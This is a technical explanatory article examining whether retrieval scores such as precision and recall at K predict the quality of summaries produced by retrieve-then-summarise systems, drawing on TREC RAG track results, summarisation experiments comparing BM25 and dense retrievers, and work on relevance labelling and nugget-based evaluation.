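# Do Retrieval Metrics Such as Precision and Recall at K Predict the Quality of Generated Summaries?

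## How retrieve-then-summarise systems work and how each half is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and a language model then writes an answer, report or summary from them. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, date the method to work that Meta AI published in 2020. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), RAG is useful because a language model that answers from its training alone often gets facts wrong, has no access to private material such as a company's records, and has no information newer than its training data.

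Engineers usually score the two halves of a retrieve-then-summarise system separately. The retriever ranks the documents in a collection for a query and passes the top K to the generator, or summariser, a language model that writes the output from them. Precision at K is the share of those K documents that are relevant, and recall at K is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the K. Many teams choose and tune a retriever on these scores, assuming that a better list of documents gives better text.

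### From query to summary

The 2025 RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, shows the whole sequence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Each request is a short paragraph, such as one about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about changes in equipment and training.

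Before any request arrives, the system builds an index, which makes a large collection quick to search. The track's organisers made its collection by cutting longer documents into passages with a sliding window. In this field a "document" means whatever unit the system indexes, so each passage counts as a document.

The retriever then ranks the documents. BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a weight for every query word that occurs in a document. The weight is higher for words that few documents contain, rises by less each time the word recurs, and is adjusted for the document's length. Dense retrieval uses a language model to turn the query and each document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. A document can therefore rank high without sharing a word with the query. The organisers' own pipeline merged 1,000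 passages from a learned keyword-style retriever with 1,000 from a dense one.

A slower and usually more accurate model then reranks the candidates by comparing the query with the text of each one. In the track's pipeline, a 32-billion-parameter language model reranked the top 1,000. The first-stage retriever and the reranker together form a retrieval stack.

The system keeps the top K results from the new list. The organisers kept 100 passages. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), who compared many retrieval stacks in *Beyond Relevance*, gave every system a budget of 50 documents. The choice of K trades precision against recall. In *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) set K to either the largest or the average number of source articles per summary in the news dataset Multi-News. With BM25, the largest number gave a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.82,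 while the average gave a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.74.

Finally, the system puts the K documents into a prompt with the query and some instructions, and the generator writes an answer. In the track, the answer could be at most 400 words, and each sentence had to cite the passages that support it. K matters here too, because a prompt has a limited length. Giorgi and colleagues tested summarisers that accept a fixed amount of text. They divided that amount equally among the documents, so a larger K could leave less of each one.

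### Scoring the ranked list

For example, a clinician might ask whether massage therapy helps people with musculoskeletal disorders. Four documents in the collection are relevant, and the retriever places them at ranks 2, 3, 5 and 8. If K is 5, the top K results include the first three and miss the fourth. The label rel(i) is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 if it is not.

| Measure | Formula | Value on this list |
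|---|---|---|
| Precision at K (P@K) | sum of rel(i) over the top K ÷ K | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall at K (R@K) | sum of rel(i) over the top K ÷ all relevant documents | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 1 if the top K contain any relevant document, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ rank of the first relevant document | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Average precision | precision at the rank of each relevant document found, summed ÷ all relevant documents | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) ÷ 4 = 0.44 |
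| DCG | sum of rel(i) ÷ log₂(i + 1) over the top K | 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.39 = 1.52 |
| nDCG | DCG ÷ DCG of a perfect ranking | 1.52 ÷ 2.56 = 0.59 |

Evaluators compute each score for one query at a time, then average the scores over a set of queries. When averaged, reciprocal rank becomes mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and average precision becomes mean average precision (MAP).

P@K and R@K do not depend on order within the top K. If the three relevant documents moved up to ranks 1, 2 and 3, precision and recall would stay at 0.60 and 0.75, while the reciprocal rank would rise to 1 and nDCG to 0.83. Precision and recall do depend on K, and at K = 8 the same ranking has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50. Hit rate and MRR suit questions that a single good document can answer. All these measures count documents one at a time, so they do not account for two documents that repeat each other or for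 one that misleads the generator.

nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) comes from Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. They objected that TREC's yes-or-no labels, under which one pertinent sentence made a document relevant, gave a marginal document the same credit as an excellent one. In nDCG, rel(i) can be a grade, for instance from 0 to 3. Their formula divides by log₂(i), starting at rank 2, whereas the form in the table, now common, divides by log₂(i + 1). On the massage list the original version gives 0.66 instead of 0.59, so nDCG figures from different software are not always comparable.

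### Where the relevance labels come from

Every number in the table depends on someone's judgement of whether a document is relevant. Traditionally, human assessors make these judgements, a practice that goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield projects in the 1960s, which compared systems on a fixed set of documents, queries and judgements. Ideally the people who asked the questions would also judge the results, but Hagen, Potthast and Stein (2023) note in their lecture materials that third parties do so in practice. In the 2025 track, assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the request it answered: 2 for one part, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. The work is slow, and NIST's assessors covered only 22 of the 105 requests. For the retrieval task, they had time to judge only three submissions from each group.

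Nobody can judge every document in a collection of millions, so the total number of relevant documents, the denominator of recall, is nearly always an estimate. Some datasets avoid this problem by defining which documents are relevant. Giorgi and colleagues counted as relevant exactly those documents that a dataset records as the proper input for a summary, its ground-truth documents. Under that rule, retrieving an equally useful article from outside that set counts as an error.

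A cheaper method is to call a document relevant if it contains the known answer to the question. This works for short factual answers, but Salemi and Zamani (2024) point out in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that it fails for long outputs, since no document contains a whole reference summary word for word. They also note that a document can help a generator without containing the answer.

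The third source of labels, now common, is a language model. Its labels often put retrieval systems in much the same order as human labels do, even where the two disagree about single documents. In one track, Upadhyay and colleagues found good agreement on the ranking of whole systems, but the best automatic judgements that participants submitted matched the human ones only 30 to 34% of the time. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on two TREC collections with grades from 0 to 3. The models graded 45 to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had and only 5 to 12% lower. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning lowered its grade.

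Inflation that affects all retrievers equally leaves their order intact, but it may not affect them equally. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier tests on Portuguese collections in which model-made labels preserved the order of systems on nDCG and MRR but not on precision and recall at 10, the type of score most teams use. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which asked models to highlight relevant passages as well as judge documents, concludes that models can greatly reduce the human work in building a test collection but cannot replace human assessors.

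### Scoring the text

Scores for the written output, or end-task scores, are harder to define because the same documents can have many good summaries. The oldest ones compare the output with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE measures shared wording by counting single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) or the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). A correct paraphrase therefore scores low, while a sentence that reverses the meaning with one "not" scores high. Copied text can also score well. On MS^2, a dataset of medical reviews, Giorgi and colleagues found that pasting in the review's background section scored 0.2 ROUGE points below the best trained summariser, which scored 19.7.

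BERTScore uses embeddings instead of exact matching. It pairs each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities, so it handles paraphrase. It agrees better with human judgement than ROUGE does, but it still needs a reference, and a wrong number or name changes the score very little.

For long answers, many evaluators now count nuggets. A nugget is one fact or point that a complete answer should contain, and nugget coverage is the share of a query's nuggets that the text contains. The 2025 track divided nuggets into "vital" and useful ones, and its strict score was the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In the track's sport example, three of the five listed nuggets are vital. The sample answer fully supports one of these, on the inequality of athletes' pay, and partly supports two, on national pride and on business interests.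 Its strict score is 1/3 because partial matches don't count.

The score depends heavily on whether people or models do the counting. On the same 22 requests, one system in the track scored 0.37 when people edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers, 0.50 when a language model did the matching, and 0.53 when models also wrote the nuggets without human editing. Labels that link nuggets to source documents also depend on who makes them. According to *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), about 69% of the links that a model made on the 2024 track's data agreed with human assessment, though the model found about 90% of the links that people did.

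An answer that contains every nugget can still be badly organised or surround the nuggets with false statements. Samuel and colleagues exclude fluency and faithfulness from their study because they consider these properties of the generator, not the retriever. The TREC track separately checks one part of faithfulness, whether each sentence's cited passage supports it. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, its average score is 0.75 per citation and 0.5 per sentence.

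In human preference tests, readers compare two texts for the same query and pick the better one, so their choices reflect readability and usefulness. However, readers who have not seen the source documents often miss omissions and plausible errors. Language models now do much of this judging more cheaply, but they have their own biases. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models prefer longer responses regardless of quality. In their own test, which compared search passages rather than summaries, the judging model changed its choice in 24 to 45% of pairs when the two passages swapped places.

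### Why teams tune on retrieval scores

Once assessors have labelled the documents for a set of queries, anyone can score a new retriever against those labels with a little arithmetic. A judgement of a generated text is hard to reuse because the next run produces a different text. In the study by Samuel and colleagues, comparing every combination of the 15 retrieval stacks and four pipelines on the 19 topics of one collection requires generating and judging 1,140 reports.

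Running the generator takes a lot of computation. Salemi and Zamani note that in a standard transformer, the usual design of a language model, computation grows with the square of the input length, so ten times as many documents can require a hundred times as much. Changing one document in the list means running the generator again, and the score for the final text does not show which document helped. Different models and prompting strategies also produce different texts from the same documents, so a change in the output score may have nothing to do with the retriever. Recomputing P@K and R@K on the same retrieved list always gives the same scores.

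All of these advantages depend on the retrieval score predicting the quality of the final result, and earlier studies of human searchers had already given reason to doubt that it does. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) chose a ranking method that had raised average precision by 81% over a baseline on old test queries. They gave both systems to 12 librarians and 12 graduate students, who had 20 minutes per query to find as many different answers as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. The searchers found 39% of the known answers with the better system and 33% with the baseline. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one of the six queries. The ranking method's advantage in average precision shrank to 17.6% on the new queries, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest benefit.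 In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) built result lists with mean average precision (MAP) between 55 and 95%. MAP had no significant relation to the time people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak relation to how many they found. In a 2012 talk, Scholer noted that MAP has a recall component, which makes it an odd measure for finding a single document. A reader's comment on Tunkelang's *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008) objected that the best TREC systems of the time reached a MAP of only 30 to 35%, so even the worst lists in the experiment were better than anything a real search engine would have returned.

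## What precision and recall leave out

Some reasons to doubt that retrieval scores predict summary quality follow from the formulas alone. Precision and recall at K have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. Multiplying each score by its denominator therefore gives the same number:

P@K × K = relevant documents in the top K = R@K × all relevant documents

For the massage list above, K was 5 and the collection held four relevant documents, so precision times K (0.60 × 5) and recall times the number of relevant documents (0.75 × 4) both equal 3. In *The relationship between Recall and Precision*, Buckland and Gey (1994) used a version of this equation to derive how the two measures behave.

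Precision at K is the number of relevant documents in the top K divided by K, and recall at K is that number divided by the total number of relevant documents. For a single query and a fixed K, both divisors are the same for every retriever, so the retriever with the higher precision always has the higher recall too.

Mean precision and mean recall can rank retrievers differently when some queries have many more relevant documents than others. Suppose K is 10, a narrow query has two relevant documents and a broad one has 20. Retriever S finds both documents for the narrow query and four for the broad one, while retriever T finds one and eight. T has the higher mean precision (0.45 against 0.30), and S has the higher mean recall (0.60 against 0.45). Each relevant document found adds the same amount to mean precision, but in mean recall one document found for the narrow query counts as much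 as ten found for the broad one. Recall on the broad query also cannot exceed 0.5, because only ten of its 20 relevant documents can be retrieved. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, removes this limit by dividing the number of relevant documents found by K whenever a query has more than K of them. The resulting score equals precision on those queries and recall on the others.

In practice, engineers who favour recall over precision choose a larger K, which passes more documents to the generator. Recall alone can't determine the best K, because it never falls as K rises ("retrieved documents are never unretrieved", as Buckland and Gey put it) and reaches 1 once the system returns the whole collection. Precision tends to favour a small K, because if a retriever does consistently better than random selection, its precision declines towards the share of relevant documents in the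 collection as K rises. On the massage list, precision peaks at 0.67 when K = 3, and recall reaches 1 at K = 8. The harmonic mean of the two (F1), the usual compromise, is 0.67 at both K = 5 and K = 8.

None of these scores measures how an extra document affects the summary or how much it costs to include. Dallaire estimated that, at November 2025 prices, giving OpenAI's GPT-5 10 passages of 500 tokens each cost $6.25 per 1,000 queries, and giving it 30 cost $18.75.

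### A better score and a poorer summary

Suppose a complete answer to a query needs five nuggets, A to E. The collection has six relevant documents, K is 4, and two retrievers return the following:

| | Retriever X | Retriever Y |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | three, each containing only A | one containing A and B, one containing C and D |
| Irrelevant documents | one | two |
| P@4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
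| R@4 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Nuggets supplied | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

X wins on both metrics. However, a summary that keeps to X's documents can contain only nugget A, while Y's documents support four nuggets.

Retrievers with the same scores can also return very different documents. If the sixth relevant document contains E, a retriever that returned it with Y's two relevant documents and one irrelevant one would match X's precision and recall and supply all five nuggets. In *CoverageBench*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) describe high recall as sufficient but not necessary for covering a topic. Strictly, only a recall of 1 guarantees full coverage. A retriever that returned every relevant document except the one with C and D would have a recall of 0.83 but supply only three nuggets. Perfect precision doesn't guarantee good coverage either. X's three relevant documents plus the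 one with A and B would give a P@4 of 1 but only two nuggets.

nDCG does not solve the problem. If X and Y both rank their relevant documents first, yes-or-no labels give X 0.83 and Y 0.64. Grading each document by the number of nuggets it contains puts Y ahead, with a DCG of 3.26 against 2.13. But if the collection held three copies of the document with A and B, a retriever that returned all three would reach 4.26 and supply only two nuggets. Copies are common in real collections. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite a finding that more than 17% of the documents in one large collection of US government web pages were essentially duplicates.

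Clarke and colleagues also give an example from real newspaper articles. They ran BM25 on the query "Norwegian Cruise Lines" and checked the top ten articles against six questions about the company. Seven articles answered at least one question, and two of those answered two each. Together, those two articles answer four of the six questions. Adding a third article that repeats one of their answers leaves the total at four, while adding the only article that names the company's private island raises it to five. Both sets of three articles have a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/7.

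This happens because each label describes one document on its own. Ranking documents by their individual probability of relevance is a long-standing rule in search, but Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that it is optimal only under certain assumptions. He identified its main weakness as considering each document independently of the rest. In a counterexample from W. S. Cooper, 150 users have the same query. Any of nine documents would satisfy 100 of them, and only a tenth document would satisfy the other 50. The rule puts the tenth last because it has a 1/3 chance of being relevant, while each of the others has a 2/3 chance. Putting it second would satisfy everyone within two documents. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, wrote that the independence assumption rarely holds and proposed counting the subtopics that a list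 covers instead, an idea that later researchers used to build further metrics.

Retriever X is realistic because documents that make the same point tend to resemble each other, so a retriever that scores one highly will often score the others highly too. According to *LANCER* (2026), which presents a reranking method for nugget coverage, most first-stage retrievers are optimised only for document relevance and favour documents with common nuggets.

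Repetition can still help with the nugget that the documents share. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small open models short questions about invented events, which the models could answer only from the documents. Each document contained enough information for a stronger model to answer the question. Exact copies or machine-made paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Documents from different genres that stated the same fact, such as a news story and a blog post, raised correctness by 17 to 47%. If independent writers produced X's three documents, nugget A may therefore be more likely to reach the summary, but the documents cannot supply B, C, D or E.

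### Assumptions about the generator

Even without any overlap between documents, a better retrieval score implies a better summary only if the generator has certain properties.

Precision and recall treat all irrelevant documents as equally harmless. For the massage question, a page about tax law and a trial of massage on healthy athletes would both count as zero. But the trial is a distractor, because a generator might report its results as if they applied to people with musculoskeletal disorders. Scoring the two alike would be correct if the generator ignored unhelpful documents or, for comparing retrievers, if every irrelevant document did the same amount of damage. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) traces the assumption that irrelevant documents are harmless to human searchers, who can skim and dismiss a useless result. It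 reports accuracy gaps of up to nine points between lists that differed only in their distractors.

With yes-or-no labels, all relevant documents are equally useful as well. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness u of a document d to a particular generator L on a query q as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

which is the accuracy of the generator's answer with the document minus its accuracy with no document. For u to be positive, the document must be relevant, the generator must not already know enough to answer, and it must be able to interpret and apply what the document contains. A relevance label covers only the first of these conditions. Equal usefulness would require every relevant document to improve the output by the same amount, for whichever generator the team happens to use. Graded labels allow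 some documents to be worth more than others, but each document still has the same grade for every generator.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also considers each document separately. Suppose the question is where the maker of a certain drug has its head office. One document names the maker, and another gives that company's address without mentioning the drug. If the generator knows neither fact, u is zero for each document, although the two together are enough to answer the question.

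The scores also differ in how they treat order. P@K and R@K give a document the same value anywhere in the top K, which is correct only if its position in the prompt has no effect on the output. nDCG, MRR and MAP give more value to higher ranks, and Samuel and colleagues note in *Beyond Relevance* that each reflects a different model of how a user browses. Reciprocal rank suits a reader who stops at the first relevant result. nDCG gives a document at rank 10 0.29 of the value it would have at rank 1, which suits a reader who gradually loses interest. A generator receives all K documents at once. nDCG's discount would fit only if the generator made steadily less use of each document from first to last, and experiments on position have found other patterns. An engineer can also reorder the documents before writing the prompt, and then the retriever's ranking no longer determines their positions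 in it.

Finally, precision and recall count a relevant document in full even if the generator could have produced the same information without it. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, turned human-written news summaries into sets of sub-questions that a good report should answer. Without any documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote reports that answered 26.7% of the sub-questions on the DUC dataset and 21.4% on Multi-News. Retrieving documents that answer those same sub-questions raises recall but may add nothing to the report.

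The assumption that the generator has no knowledge of its own is close to true for private records, events after the model's training, and the events that Ross and colleagues invented. Their models answered only 1 to 3% of questions about those invented events correctly without documents. Evaluators can also enforce this assumption with rules. Trappolini and colleagues told their models to decline to answer when the documents were insufficient, and counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained at least one relevant passage.

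### Recall as a ceiling

There is still a good argument for recall. Samuel and colleagues point out in *CoverageBench* that a grounded summary contains only what its documents support, so the generator cannot include a nugget that the retriever missed. The summary's nugget coverage therefore cannot exceed that of the retrieved documents.

This limit equals R@K in the special case where every relevant document contains exactly one nugget and no two contain the same one. A recall of 0.5 then means that the best possible grounded summary has half the nuggets. If the generator also ignores irrelevant documents and uses everything in the relevant ones, its summary reaches the limit, and recall predicts its nugget coverage exactly. A team with such a generator would get the best coverage by making K as large as its budget and the prompt allow.

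Dallaire thinks strong current models come fairly close to ignoring noise. Citing earlier studies and his own observations, he suggests that well-prompted models can resist even closely related distractors, and that what matters is whether the decisive evidence is in the top K. He calls this a hypothesis and leaves a formal test to later work. His main score therefore doesn't penalise distractors. For weaker generators, he recommends also reporting the share of the top K graded 1 or 2 out of 5. That share is 1 minus precision, with grades of 3 and above counting as relevant, so like precision it treats all low-graded documents as equally harmful. In his tests, adding a reranker raised normalised recall at 10 from 0.592 to 0.835 and his main score from 0.566 to 0.804. Both scores come from the same relevance labels, so their agreement is not evidence about the generated text.

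For questions with a short answer, one good passage is often enough, and the hit rate limits the share of questions a generator can answer correctly. Trappolini and colleagues retrieved 25 passages per question for 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. At least one passage was relevant for 87% of the questions, so a perfect generator under their rules would answer 87% correctly and decline the rest. When they used the relevance labels to pick the best five passages, the six models they tested answered 72 to 78% correctly.

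The gap was wider for long reports. Ju and colleagues had a language model rate which sub-questions each passage answered. They used these ratings to build a small set of passages that together answered every sub-question, and gave it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's reports answered 64.6% of the sub-questions on DUC and 61.8% on Multi-News, while the human-written summaries answered 95.3% and 94.1%. More than a third of the available content was therefore lost during generation. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might lose less.

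## Summarisation experiments that compare retrievers

The easiest way to test whether retrieval metrics predict summary quality is to give the same summariser documents from two retrievers and check whether the better retrieval score goes with the better summary. Giorgi and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022). Most of their summarisers are much weaker than current language models, which limits how far the results apply today.

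### Adding a search step to five datasets

The team started from five existing summarisation datasets. Each example pairs a set of documents with a summary that a person wrote.

| Dataset | What the summary is | Documents per example (mean / most) | Documents in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | A news summary of about 270 words | 2.7 / 10 | 154,544 |
| WCEP-10 | A news summary of about 33 words, from Wikipedia's Current Events Portal | 9.1 / 10 | 92,560 |
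| Multi-XScience | The related-work section of a scientific paper | 4.1 / 20 | 165,546 |
| MS^2 | The main findings of a biomedical review | 17 / 25 | 415,333 |
| Cochrane | The main findings of a medical review | 9 / 25 | 51,208 |

None of these datasets involves searching, so the team pooled all the documents in each one into an index and searched it with two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever Contriever. The datasets also had no queries, so the team used the reference summary as the query, except on MS^2, where the review's background section worked better.

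They set K to the largest number of documents per example, the average number, or the true number for each example. The last setting is idealised because a real system does not know how many relevant documents exist. It also makes precision and recall equal.

The summarisers were PRIMERA, PEGASUS, LSG-BART and LED, each fine-tuned (trained further) by its developers or the team on the dataset used to test it. The team also tested GPT-3.5, but only with BM25 and only on the two news datasets, because the medical inputs were too long for it and its training data probably included the scientific papers. The main score was the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. For each setting, the team reported the difference between this score and the same summariser's score with the ground-truth documents.

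### Better retrieval scores and worse summaries

The table gives results for LED on the two medical datasets and for PRIMERA on the others. A negative change means that summaries were worse with the retrieved documents than with the ground-truth documents.

| Dataset | K | BM25: P / R | BM25: ROUGE change | Contriever: P / R | Contriever: ROUGE change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 25 | 0.17 / 0.57 | −0.28 | 0.20 / 0.64 | −0.94 |
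| Cochrane | 9 | 0.31 / 0.44 | +0.34 | 0.35 / 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Cochrane | true number | 0.40 / 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.44 / 0.44 | +0.25 |
| MS^2 | 25 | 0.16 / 0.22 | −0.14 | 0.18 / 0.25 | −0.43 |
| MS^2 | 17 | 0.18 / 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.21 / 0.21 | −0.37 |
| MS^2 | true number | 0.18 / 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.21 | −0.32 |
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 0.63 / 0.67 | −1.02 | 0.63 / 0.67 | +0.10 |
| WCEP-10 | 9 | 0.66 / 0.64 | −0.90 | 0.66 / 0.63 | −0.14 |
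| WCEP-10 | true number | 0.67 / 0.67 | −0.53 | 0.66 / 0.66 | +0.29 |
| Multi-News | 10 | 0.22 / 0.82 | −7.39 | 0.21 / 0.80 | −7.77 |
| Multi-News | 3 | 0.64 / 0.74 | −2.82 | 0.59 / 0.70 | −3.31 |

On Cochrane at K = 25, Contriever beat BM25 on both precision and recall, but its summaries lost more than three times as much ROUGE. The same happened at K = 9 but not when K equalled the true number of documents. On MS^2, Contriever had better retrieval scores but worse summaries at every K. On WCEP-10, Contriever gave better summaries although its precision and recall were the same as BM25's or 0.01 lower.

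Including the other summarisers and Multi-XScience, there are 24 comparisons in which only the retriever differs. The retriever with the higher recall gave the better ROUGE score in 12 and the worse score in 10. In the remaining two, both on WCEP-10, the retrievers tied on precision and recall. Giorgi and colleagues counted similar numbers of wrong inclusions and omissions for the two retrievers. They concluded that each retriever makes characteristic errors that precision and recall do not fully capture.

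### How strong the inversions are

The gaps between the retrievers are small. As a rough guide, the team treated 0.5 ROUGE as a notable difference, because summarisation papers report an average improvement of about that size. All three gaps on MS^2 are about 0.3. The inverted gaps on Cochrane are 0.66 and 0.71, measured on 470 examples.

The team tested each retriever's results against those from the ground-truth input, but did not test whether the two retrievers' results differed significantly from each other. On Cochrane at K = 25, the drop in ROUGE was significant for Contriever but not for BM25, which does not establish a difference between the two. The results at the three K settings are also not independent confirmations, because they use the same examples and many of the same documents.

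The medical summarisers may also have made little use of the documents, in which case no retrieval score could predict their output. On MS^2, copying the background text scored within 0.2 points of the trained model. On Cochrane, the team took a summary of similar length from a different review and scored it as if it were the answer. It scored 12.4, against 17.4 for the trained model. With BM25 at K = 9, fewer than a third of the documents were the right ones, yet the summaries scored slightly higher than those written from the ground-truth documents.

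A comparison of two versions of PRIMERA supports this explanation. The fine-tuned version lost 2.82 points on Multi-News when it received BM25's top three articles instead of the ground-truth ones. The version without fine-tuning, which started about eight points lower, lost only 0.09. On WCEP-10 and Multi-XScience, the version without fine-tuning scored slightly higher with retrieved documents than with the ground-truth ones.

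On Multi-News, where the summarisers depended most on their input, BM25 had better precision and recall than Contriever at every K, and its summaries had better ROUGE scores in all nine comparisons. The medical inversions are therefore weak evidence about capable summarisers. The WCEP-10 result is harder to dismiss, because a mismatched summary scored only 8.0 there while the trained models scored nearly 36, and most of the gaps between retrievers exceeded 0.5. But the retrievers had almost identical precision and recall, so this result shows that summary quality can differ when retrieval scores are nearly equal, not that a clearly better retriever can lead to worse summaries.

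Using the reference summary as the query may also lead BM25 to favour documents whose wording raises ROUGE, even if the dataset does not label them as relevant, because BM25 and ROUGE both reward shared words. This could explain the Cochrane result, although BERTScore, which doesn't require exact matches, ranked the retrievers in the same order there. It can't explain the WCEP-10 result, where BM25 did worse. The team acknowledged that these queries probably inflated both the retrieval and summarisation results. They had tried generating queries with a language model, but precision and recall on a sample of Multi-News fell by at least eight percentage points.

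### More recall from a larger K

K had a much larger effect than the retriever. On Multi-News, going from BM25's top 3 documents to its top 10 raised recall by only 0.08 and cut precision by two-thirds, because on average only 0.3 of the seven extra documents were relevant. ROUGE loss grew from 2.82 to 7.39 for PRIMERA, from 2.08 to 8.49 for PEGASUS and from 1.77 to 6.44 for LSG-BART.

Besides adding irrelevant articles, a larger K left less room for each one. The average article had 788 words. PEGASUS accepts 1,024 tokens, or about 340 per article at K = 3 and 100 at K = 10. PRIMERA accepts 4,096 tokens, enough for most articles in full at K = 3 but for only about half of an average one at K = 10. Some of the loss therefore came from cutting the relevant articles short, which matters much less for models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. GPT-3.5 also did worse with 10 documents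 than with 3, but its loss grew only from 1.59 to 2.46.

Giorgi and colleagues recommended tuning retrieval for precision, based partly on these results and partly on the simulated errors described in the next section. They found that the average number of relevant documents was the best practical choice of K, if a team can estimate it accurately. This advice is useful for deciding how many documents to keep, but less useful for choosing a retriever. At K = 9 and K = 25 on Cochrane, and at every K on MS^2, the retriever with the higher precision gave the lower ROUGE score. They also recommended that teams consider summary scores alongside precision and recall when tuning a pipeline, which addresses this problem.

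The team checked the automatic scores with a small human evaluation. Three authors who had not seen any outputs beforehand compared 50 pairs of Multi-News summaries. In each pair, PRIMERA had written one summary from the ground-truth articles and the other from BM25's top three. Excluding ties, the readers preferred the ground-truth version 60 times to 23 for its coverage of the reference summary and 69 times to 27 for capturing the key ideas. This confirms that imperfect retrieval harms summaries in ways that people notice. The evaluation does not test the inversions, because the readers saw no summaries from Contriever's documents.

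The examples also show that recall can be a poor guide to the quality of a single summary. One reference summary described a fundraising campaign for the actress Dawn Wells. BM25 found both relevant articles, so recall was 1, but it also returned an article about a campaign for a musician whose wife had died in childbirth, and PRIMERA's summary was about the musician. In another example, the retriever added a story about a woman who had deliberately jumped from a cruise ship, and the summary then said that a different woman, who had fallen from a ship, had deliberately jumped.

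When the team fine-tuned the summarisers further on retrieved documents, some, including PRIMERA on Multi-News, became less sensitive to imperfect retrieval. On several datasets, the extra training also made their summaries of ground-truth documents worse. The relationship between retrieval scores and summary quality therefore depends partly on the documents used to train the summariser.

### Stories and meetings

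In *ODSUM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) objected to using reference summaries as queries. They also argued that Giorgi and colleagues' collections contained too few documents on each topic, so retrieving a wrong document harmed the summary unusually badly. They built two datasets from existing questions. The first has 127 science-fiction stories, split into 1,190 chapters, and 635 questions with four reference answers each. The second has 232 meeting transcripts, averaging about 7,200 tokens, and 436 questions.

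The same problem also affected their queries. A language model rewrote the story questions to make sense without the story, and for the version the team chose, it used the story's title and one of the reference answers. In their comparison of query versions, BM25's precision at 3 was 0.48 with the original questions and 0.74 with the rewritten ones.

The team compared BM25, Contriever and an embedding model from OpenAI. Their main summary score was G-EVAL, in which a language model rates a text by following written instructions. Here, GPT-3.5 compared each summary with the reference for consistency and relevance. Higher scores are better.

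| Documents from | Stories: R@8 | Stories: GPT-4 | Meetings: R@3 | Meetings: GPT-4 | Meetings: GPT-3.5 | Meetings: Llama 2 70B | Meetings: BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 | 34.2 | 0.20 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Contriever | 0.35 | 36.6 | 0.13 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.42 | 38.9 | 0.19 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| Ground truth | – | 46.5 | – | 36.4 | 33.7 | 32.3 | 25.7 |

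On stories, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and BART all wrote better summaries with retrievers that had higher recall. On meetings, BM25 had the best precision and recall at every K tested, but the three larger models wrote their worst summaries from its documents. Contriever found about a third fewer of the labelled meetings than BM25, yet GPT-4 scored seven points higher with it. Only BART, a much older model that accepts at most 1,024 tokens, did best with BM25.

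Zhou and colleagues concluded that the dense retrievers were really better and that summary scores are the better guide to retriever quality. Another explanation is that the labels were incomplete. To make questions that span several meetings, the team merged groups of two to six similar questions from the original dataset, and they labelled as relevant only the meetings those questions came from. But 137 of the transcripts are about designing the same remote control, and 131 of those mention its buttons. A dense retriever could return an unlabelled meeting with a useful discussion of buttons, and it would be counted as an error. In that case, the precision and recall figures would be wrong, and better labels might remove the inversion.

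The study also raised doubts about ROUGE. With the ground-truth chapters, GPT-4 scored below BART on ROUGE-2 (10.2 against 11.6) but far above it on G-EVAL (46.5 against 20.6). ROUGE may therefore have been poorly suited to detecting the small differences in the earlier experiment, at least for models that paraphrase freely.

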